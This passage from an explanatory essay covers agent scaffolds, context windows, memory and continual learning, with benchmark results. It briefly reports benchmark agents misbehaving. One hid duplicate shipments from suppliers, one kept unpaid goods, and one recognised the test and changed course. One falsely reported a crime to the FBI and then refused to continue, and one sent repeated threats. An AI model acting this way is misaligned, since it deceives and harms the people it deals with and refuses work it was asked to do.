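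Anthropic's service for running agents originally kept the scaffold, the log of the run and the model's working files in one container (an isolated software environment), so a container failure lost the whole session. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container. In the new design, as Anthropic describes it, a fresh copy of the scaffold can read the log and continue from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an ordinary tool error and can request a new sandbox.

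### Scaffold against model

The argument over how much such software can achieve began within weeks of AutoGPT's release. In April 2023, Seth Herd predicted in a LessWrong post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, that programs like AutoGPT would make the models inside them much more capable. Herd thought that dividing goals into subtasks, reviewing progress and remembering past events were central to human intelligence, and programmers had added crude versions of all three within days. In the comments, Herd wrote that wrappers "might easily add a lot".

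A skeptical commenter argued from AutoGPT's failures that the design of the wrapper shouldn't matter much, because a bare-bones loop would have been enough if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the world. Another commenter, who had been running Dungeons & Dragons games with ChatGPT, found that design mattered a lot. The games improved when the software summarized the conversation each time the context window filled up, and ran more smoothly when a second model pruned the text after every exchange.

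Later measurements on programming tasks support Herd on the size of the effect. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. The best and worst scaffolds running the same model were 19.4 percentage points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in the same scaffold were 22.8 points apart. Both gaps depend on which systems people happened to submit, so their similar size is partly luck.

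Comparing the same models in two scaffolds is more informative. With mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.9%. With OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.4%, slightly more than Claude 4 Sonnet did with mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands helped the newer model less, adding 5.5 points compared with 13.6 for the older one.

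Fan and colleagues tested four models with a context window of 128,000 tokens, changing one part of the scaffold at a time. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The last column shows results for a scaffold that never shortened the history, so a run ended when the history exceeded the window.

| Model | Full scaffold | No written plan | Command line only | No shortening of history |
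|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% | 67.4% |

The plan nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest model, while for the two best it mainly cut the cost per task, by about 30%. Specialized tools for reading and editing files also helped the smallest model, which otherwise kept calling tools that didn't exist. The largest Nemotron did better without them and cost half as much to run, because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral needed the tools for these repairs but did better without them on a set of command-line tasks. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but there is evidently no single best scaffold, and the right choice depends partly on which tools a model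 learned to use in training.

A bad scaffold can make a strong model perform poorly. When Fan and colleagues cut the context window to 32,000 tokens and left the history unmanaged, the largest Nemotron solved only 6.4% of the tasks, fewer than the smallest one did under the same conditions. Managing the history brought it back to between 51% and 58%. AutoGPT's window was a quarter of that size, so crude software was probably holding GPT-4 back. But a good scaffold didn't make up for a weak model. The smallest Nemotron solved at most 26.4% of the tasks in any arrangement, which gives the skeptic some support.

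Scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve, but only for familiar kinds of work. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold. On a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The researchers suspect that developers have trained recent models on many tasks of this type. In ProgramBench, a less familiar test, the agent can run an existing program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. There, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, apparently because weaker ones couldn't use its extra features.

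| Scaffold on ProgramBench | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The researchers built NanoHarness by adding five simple parts to mini-SWE-agent. It scored within about two points of the commercial products, so the skeptic may have been right that exact design matters little once the basic parts are there. Much of its benefit came from better-directed exploration. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, the agent in the plain scaffold tried out the original 133 times, and its copy passed a quarter of the tests. With NanoHarness, it tried out the original 43 times, and its copy passed two-thirds. When rebuilding a calendar program, the agent explored too little in the plain scaffold, stopping after three trials, and NanoHarness raised that to 45. All these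 models ran with their written reasoning switched off, and scaffolds might add less when it is on.

Changes to prompts alone have also helped, as clearer roles did in ChatDev, though their effect is hard to isolate. NanoHarness includes written guides to jobs such as debugging, which the model can load when needed, but they helped only modestly. On ProgramBench, helper agents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered scores. Helpers instructed to study the original program, compare outputs and review the finished copy raised scores by 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. The two groups differed mostly in their instructions.

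Rajasekaran also improved the tester by rewriting its prompt. In early runs, the tester found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and revised the instructions. In related work on web design, adding a list of criteria to the prompt improved the model's first drafts, before any feedback. But Anthropic reports that gains from both prompts and scaffolds had "hit ceilings" before this redesign.

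Software that compensates for a model's weakness can become useless when the weakness goes away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the window and start a fresh agent from notes. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the resets became "dead weight". Rajasekaran expects new kinds of scaffold to replace old ones, as better models make harder tasks worth attempting. Other parts of the software will still be needed however capable the model becomes. For example, the stock-ordering agent can't recall a manager's approval after a crash unless something outside the model has recorded it.

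## Longer context and outside memory

The stock-ordering agent needs an outside record because its model can use only what fits in the prompt, and in 2023 that was very little. Early agents may have failed because they forgot what they had done. An agent that can no longer see its last search may repeat it, and one that can't see why it rejected a supplier may write to the same supplier the next day. If forgetting was the main problem, a longer context window alone would prevent many small failures.

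### How much an agent forgets

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, counting the model's reply and the result of its action. A 200-step run produces 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's standard window of 8,192 tokens had room for at most eight steps, because the instructions and the next reply had to fit too. From the ninth step on, each new step displaced an old one. By the end of the run, the window held at most 4% of the history.

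A million-token window would hold this run five times over. But the model has to process the history again at every step, so the total grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If each step adds $k$ tokens, a run of $n$ steps requires the model to read

$$k + 2k + \cdots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is 20.1 million for the 200-step run. At GPT-4's original price of three cents per thousand prompt tokens, that would have cost about $600, compared with less than $50 for an agent that saw only the last eight steps. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that compares models, lists a price of $5 per million tokens for an Anthropic model with a million-token window. At that price the same reading costs about $100, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

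Context windows grew quickly at first, reaching 128,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo by the end of 2023. In February 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models with windows of 100,000 to 2 million tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives a limit of 1 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and LLM Stats lists the same limit for a Google model. That is about 120 times GPT-4's standard window, but about half the longest window in *Vending-Bench*.

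### The length a model accepts and the length it uses well

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, traces this concern to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper in which Liu and colleagues found that models made worse use of information in the middle of a long input than of information near either end. Most of an agent's run falls in the middle, because the goal is usually at the start of the prompt and the latest result is at the end.

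Many later tests hide a "needle", such as one odd sentence, in a long "haystack" of other text and ask the model to find it. RULER adds harder versions of any length. NoLiMa words the question differently from the needle, so the model can't just look for matching words. According to Mittal's summary of the results, models generally worked well only on text much shorter than their windows allowed. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports that leading models have since improved so much that RULER barely distinguishes between them. They still make many mistakes on OOLONG, a newer test.

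*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) made the search harder without making the input longer. In one task, the model reads about 128,000 tokens of random strings and has to find five in a row that are in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but accuracy fell sharply when the input included eight decoys (runs of five with a single pair out of order) or when the models had to find the longest ordered run instead of a run of a given length. Each reply was capped at 16,000 tokens, which limited how much of the list the models could work through in writing. An agent with a code interpreter could solve the same puzzle with a short program. Still, the test shows that a model can accept an input, do well on an easy question about it and fail on a slightly harder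 one.

Length by itself may do less harm than text that resembles the answer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* reports a small trial in which the open model gpt-oss-20b solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of digit-free prose. Its failure rate stayed within four percentage points throughout. An agent's history is much more like Jain and Velingker's decoys. It may contain six versions of the same file, or prices from four suppliers over several months, when only one version or price is the right one to use.

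Developers don't always test a model at the full input length used in training. The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training stage with inputs of 256,000 tokens but gives test results only up to 128,000. It states that its scores "do not establish performance at 256K".

Results for whole agents are less encouraging than results for single questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task appeared within a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window. The transcripts mostly showed agents losing track of the goal and repeating themselves, two of the faults people had blamed on AutoGPT's short memory.

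Mittal tried to separate the effect of a long history from the effect of many steps. Nine models did the same operations, such as updating several account balances, under three conditions: one operation per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all the operations in a single prompt. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by a little over a third with the full history and by half with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that agents get worse because of the number of steps, not the length of the text.

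The safer conclusion is that shortening a history can remove something the model needs. MAKER did very well with no history, but its prompt always contained the complete position of the disks, which a vote had just selected. Mittal's models were also mostly old or small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones might perform better with a shortened history.

### Substitutes for a longer window

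A long enough run will exceed any context window, and a user may not want to pay for the model to reread everything. Scaffolds therefore have several ways to work with less text.

The scaffold can prompt the model to summarize old steps and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. The model has to select what to keep before it is clear which details later steps will need. In the museum example, a summary would almost certainly keep the figure of 48,000 visitors and could easily drop the web address that showed the figure came from the wrong Milford. Long runs also need summaries of summaries. If each round preserves 95% of the details that matter, ten rounds preserve about 60%. Mistakes in a summary are also hard to spot because the original text needed to check it is gone.

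Dropping the output of old tool calls is cruder but often safer. The history still records that the agent opened a file, but not what the file contained. If 800 of the 1,000 tokens in each step are tool output, keeping only the newest output lets an 8,192-token window cover about 37 steps instead of eight. The agent can reopen the file if needed, though this takes another step. It can't recover the old version of a web page that has changed or a confirmation number that appeared only once.

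An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. Notes survive when the scaffold shortens the history, but they contain only what the agent chose to record, and they help only if the agent reads them. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents a scratchpad for a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never opened it again, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summary may still have helped the model reason. The person who did the same job used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

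Notes preserve bad decisions as well as good ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a later version of this simulation, Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding the duplicates from suppliers.

Retrieval by similarity, which AutoGPT used, saves the agent from having to know which note to open. Backlund and Petersson's agents had this too. Their database compared the embedding $a$ of a query with the embedding $b$ of each stored text, using

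$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The formula measures whether two texts are about similar things. It doesn't measure whether a text is true or still current. "Cola costs $1.20" and "Cola now costs $1.55" would have very similar embeddings, so a search for the price of cola might return the old one first. Adding dates helps, but then the scaffold needs a rule for using them.

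Finally, the scaffold can give parts of the job to separate agents that start with empty contexts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a system in which each agent has a budget of 8,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's window in 2023. Together, the agents answer questions about much longer documents because each handles only a small part. However, they lose whatever an agent leaves out of its report. The loss is small when counting how often a name appears, since the agents' counts can be added together. It is larger when a remark on page 3 only becomes important because of something on page 400, and no single agent reads both.

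### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether agents can keep doing a simple job for months. The agent starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine, which costs $2 a day. The agent searches for wholesalers, emails them to order products, and sets prices. A helper agent stands in for a person at the machine, stocking it and collecting the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

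None of this work is difficult, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history in most of the experiments, with a scratchpad and two databases for anything older. Each model had five runs, and one person did the job once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth at the end | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
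| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average, the best model made far more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The person had no earlier experience with the task and thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts.

Most derailed runs began when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email would give the expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent would tell its helper to stock the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods were not due until later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often treated it as a crisis.

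In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model also got the rules wrong, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business, and announced that the business had closed. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI and refused every later prompt to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the model searched for someone to resolve the delivery problem, and later began to write its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold couldn't carry out. Nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once. More than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed, it identified that the delivery email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, and it started selling again.

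Backlund and Petersson checked whether these failures happened when the memory filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which the 30,000 tokens filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. They concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

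The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.167 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one (the 95% range is roughly −0.56 to 0.75). Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, as expected if forgetting were the cause, since an agent only starts to forget at that point. GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when tested at 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. But each setting had only five runs, and this model's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

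The transcripts are more convincing evidence. For eight of the nine models, the memory took a month or more to fill, while an order arrived within days. The supplier's email was therefore almost certainly still in the context window when the agent misread it, and a longer window would have made no difference.

### Later scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier net worth. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon was in the lead by mid-November 2026.

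| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

In the original test, every model's tool use declined over time. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, so long runs no longer have to end in collapse.

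Longer context windows are probably not the main reason for the improvement. A summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming of older text. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, roughly a thousand times what fits in that window. If the limit is right, the top models succeeded even though they could see only a tiny fraction of what they had written at any one time. Better notes may explain part of the improvement, but the models' scores differ widely even though they all have the same tools, so much of it must come from the models themselves.

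The scores also depend on things other than memory. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, which presumably helped its balance. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and remembered details of Backlund and Petersson's paper from its training. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary. 新智元 also mentions weak memory among Claude Fable 5.2's problems.

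Even the best models still forget. When Andon Labs looked for lies in the agents' emails to suppliers, it couldn't count every false price as a lie, because models "misremember prices all the time". It counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window then or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The agent has a notebook that survives compaction, and it can look up past sales, stock and finances in a database at any time, so forgetting is a less likely explanation for poor results. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of the five still did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. In the transcripts, agents attempted impossible actions, handled stock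 commitments badly, and failed to turn what they had observed into better ordering rules.

### What a longer window fixes

The original hypothesis is right about some failures. With a million-token window, an agent can keep a 200-step run in view and check what it tried at step 12. BabyAGI's two weather forecasts would probably have matched, though both would still have been invented. The largest measured effect comes from Fan and colleagues' tests on software bugs, where the largest Nemotron model succeeded about 90% less often after they cut its unmanaged window to a quarter of its size. The drop came more from running out of room than from forgetting. Managing the history recovered most of the lost successes, so software can often substitute for a longer window.

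A longer context doesn't help when an agent fails to use information it already has. The vending agents misread emails that were still in their context, and the web agents repeated themselves even though their goal and earlier attempts were in the prompt.

A longer context window can preserve mistakes that a shorter one would have lost, and the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured depends on earlier mistakes staying in the context. But forgetting doesn't reliably fix a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of failing to deliver goods that had arrived, and it was still sending threats after "77 consecutive days" of fees. Its memory filled after 32 days on average, so the original misunderstanding had probably dropped out of the context long before then. However, the model had repeated the accusation in an email every day, which kept it in the context. Deliberately deleting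 such a mistake can also backfire if its effects remain in the outside world, as the edited-history experiment showed.

A million-token context window would have helped the Milford agent somewhat. The first search result would have stayed in the prompt, including the web address that the agent's note left out, so the agent could have traced the figure of 48,000 visitors to the wrong museum. But it would have needed a reason to check. By the end of the run, the false figure would have been in the search result, the note, the overcrowding calculation and the draft, while the true figure would have been in only one sentence from the museum's website. Even if the agent had found its mistake, it would have lost what it had learned when the run ended, unless something saved that information for the next application.

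## Learning on the job

A clerk who had confused the two Milfords once would probably check the web address next time. Many of an agent's failures may likewise come from small local facts that appear in no training data, such as a supplier that ignores emails without an account number, or a database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An employee gets each of these wrong once and remembers it, but a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encounters them as new on every job. If such quirks cause a large share of failures, agents could become much more reliable by learning from experience while they work, which is called online learning or continual learning.

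### Twenty quirks in a hundred jobs

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs for one office. Each job involves one of 20 quirks, and the agent fails whenever it meets a quirk it doesn't know. An agent that never learns fails all 100 jobs, while one that remembers each quirk after failing on it once fails at most 20. If every quirk is equally likely on each job, the learning agent fails about eight of the first ten jobs but only one or two of the last 50. Most benchmarks reset the agent after every task, so both agents would score zero on them.

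Online learning theory has a more general version of this result, known as a mistake bound. In the halving algorithm, a textbook method, the learner starts with a list of $N$ possible rules, one of which is always right. For each job it chooses between two options by a majority vote of the rules still on the list. It then finds out the right answer and crosses off every rule that voted for the wrong one. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half the remaining rules voted wrongly, so at least half of them disappear. After $M$ mistakes, at most $N/2^M$ rules remain. The right rule never leaves the list, so $N/2^M$ is at least 1, and

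$$M \le \log_2 N$$

If each of the 20 quirks has two possible remedies, there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations of remedies, and the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If the quirks are related, so that only 1,000 of those combinations can occur, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of jobs. An agent with a constant error rate makes twice as many mistakes in twice as many jobs, while this learner would make no more than 20 in a million jobs. But the bound assumes that the right rule is on the list, that the learner gets the correct answer after every job, and that the office never changes. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a language model will fail to apply a lesson it has stored. If the agent remembers a known quirk only 80% of the time, and each quirk comes up five times, it fails about 36 jobs instead of 20.

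### Keeping written lessons

The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to save lessons as text and add them to later prompts. In 2023, Reflexion used such notes for new attempts at the same task. Newer methods carry lessons over to different tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe one that works as follows:

1. The scaffold searches the memory for similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the prompt.
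2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
4. The model writes several short lessons. A success yields a strategy to reuse, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid.
5. The scaffold adds the new lessons to the memory.

The table shows success rates on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. In the last column, the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons. The score is for one attempt picked at random, so the improvement doesn't come from choosing the best of five.

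| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. Lessons from failures contributed a good part of the benefit. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both.

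These gains are useful but far smaller than in the 20-quirk example. WebArena was not designed around recurring quirks, and ReasoningBank is designed to store general strategies, such as checking an identifier twice, rather than details. An agent that does not store details may miss the local facts that matter to the hypothesis.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the details. In their method, ACE, one copy of the model attempts the task, a second reviews the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third writes them up as short, separate entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into a playbook that the agent reads on later tasks. Each entry has counts of how often it helped and how often it misled the agent.

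The separate entries prevent a problem that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. An older method had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% without notes.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated email, files and other apps, a plain ReAct agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4%. The same model averaged 56.1% with ACE, which learned while doing the tasks and never saw the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 59.5% comes from an agent that first practiced on separate training tasks, so 56.1% is the better measure of learning on the job.

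### Do agents improve with practice?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to the 20 quirks. In one of its six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that remembers how the database works should improve as it goes. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

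To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. If the average scores are $r_{\text{exp}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$, and the best possible score is $r_{\max}$, then

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard reports how much agents gain from experience. A gain of 100% would mean that experience had raised an agent from its fresh score to the maximum. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no memory software and the full history of earlier tasks in its prompt, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE came tenth with 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, more than any other system, compared with about $30 for the plain history.

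ACE's poor result here is consistent with its good one on AppWorld, where apps work the same way from task to task and failing code produces an error, so the lessons stay true and the feedback is clear. But even with the relevant experience in view, the agents in Asawa and colleagues' tests used only part of it. Many formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

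Epoch AI, a research group, tests whether agents learn from practice by having them play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. An agent usually plays ten games, keeps notes between them, and knows that only the last two count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no improvement over as many as 30 games. The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer kinds of card deck than the older Opus 4.1.

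That finding was out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares an agent's better score in its last two games with its better score when it gets only two games in total. By October, practice added five objectives out of 21 to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setup, and two or three to the scores of other frontier models. Epoch AI attributes the change to more capable models taking better notes. It had left the note-taking to the agents, even after an outside audit found that they didn't resolve contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, so the improvement probably came more from the models than from memory software.

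Agents have also become better at learning within a single run. ARC-AGI-3 places them in unfamiliar environments and counts the actions they take to work out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a test of very long runs, finds that the speed at which frontier models learn from their surroundings doubles about every three months.

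### Changing the weights

A system can train the model on a lesson instead of saving it as text. In test-time training, the system temporarily adjusts the model's weights to suit the input. For example, it might train on variations of a puzzle's worked examples before attempting the puzzle. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, in which the model writes its own training material and the changes to its weights can last.

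SEAL has to learn how to write good training material. Given a passage, the model writes several sets of notes on what the passage implies. The system trains a copy of the model on each set, then tests each copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It then trains the model to write more notes like those that produced the best-scoring copy. After two rounds with 50 passages each, Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on new passages. The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without seeing the passage.

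| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage taught the model almost nothing. Training on notes helped much more, and notes from a small model that had been trained to write them worked slightly better than notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. Even then, the model got more than half the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages partly because the model handles them easily when they are in its prompt, so pasting in the text is the better method for a single short passage. Changing the weights makes more sense when there is too much text to fit in the prompt.

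SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage during its own training, and testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a hypothetical system that could rewrite its scaffold as well as its weights, but uses SEAL's narrower version, where the model produces only training data and settings.

Developers can also collect agents' runs over some weeks or months and periodically train the next version of the model on the successful ones. This kind of training helped the small PaLM models in the ReAct experiments. DAgger, a related method, is more demanding because it needs an expert's corrections. Retraining suits skills that many customers need, but it is too slow for learning the quirks of one office, and a quirk that appeared in only a few of millions of runs might barely change the weights.

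Copies of an agent can share what they learn, which gives them one advantage over employees. If 50 agents each had to discover the same 20 quirks, they could fail up to 1,000 jobs. With a shared memory, they would fail at most 20 in total, provided no two agents met a new quirk at the same time. Further copies become less valuable as the memory fills up. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes its host, Dwarkesh Patel, as saying that the first thousand AI consultants would learn "a ton from deployment" and the next thousand would learn less.

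### The dispute over continual learning

Patel is the best-known advocate of the view that continual learning is a major missing ability. The subtitle of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls it "a huge bottleneck". After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, he wrote that it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A model might pick clips from a transcript fairly well on its first day, but he had no way to help it improve over the following months, as he could with a human editor.

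Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also says agents lack continual learning, among other things. In an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast titled "AGI is still a decade away", he said the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, agreed with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In a 2025 essay on the "era of experience", he and David Silver argued that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, and less from human text. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton rejects even the term "continual learning", saying "It's just learning." Sutton and Javed believe the world is too complex for any model to learn in advance, so an agent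 has to keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with methods like SEAL. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has not yet done so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposing view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, arguing that today's methods are nearly enough. He said that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that the context window adds a kind of on-the-job learning. That learning is "a little weaker and a little short term", but a million tokens can hold what takes a person days or weeks to read. He thought the two together "may just be enough" for AI that could do most expert work, though he wasn't certain. He described longer context as an engineering problem and thought there was a good chance that someone would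 solve continual learning within a year or two. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted this would happen in 2026.

Amodei's main example was programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is "an external scaffold of memory", and most jobs have nothing like it. He also doubted that context windows would grow enough, since they had barely grown for two years.

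Amodei and Patel disagree partly because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Quirks are easy to write down. Twenty of them at 50 words each come to about 1,300 tokens, which would have fitted into GPT-4's window in 2023. An editor's sense of what an audience likes is much harder to write down, because the editor may not be able to explain it. Amodei's argument works well for quirks, and Patel's is strongest for knowledge like the editor's. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggests that even Patel's example is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". A model given every past post or episode, labeled by topic and success, could find the patterns in its context. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that the user learns too. Once a person has worked out how to get an AI to do a task, "that's it, it's done".

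Patel (2025) also argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies' heavy spending on training models to use browsers and spreadsheets would be pointless if a model that learned like a person were close. The spending is some evidence of what the companies expect, but they might pay for such training anyway if it earned back its cost within a year, or as insurance.

The experiments partly support both sides. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, the relevant experience was often already in the context and agents used only a quarter of its potential value, so longer windows alone would not have closed the gap. But in Earthborne Rangers, agents went from no measurable learning to a clear gain within a few months, with fixed weights and ordinary notes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that on-the-job learning has to wait for a new kind of model. Still, ten games are a much shorter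 trial than Patel's six months, and longer practice had added little for the models that Epoch AI tested up to September.

### False lessons and lost skills

An agent that learns can also learn something false. In the halving algorithm, a single wrong report about which answer was right can cross off the correct rule permanently. A safer learner halves the weight of each rule that seems wrong instead of discarding it, and follows the weighted majority. If the best rule appears to be wrong $m$ times, this learner appears to be wrong at most about

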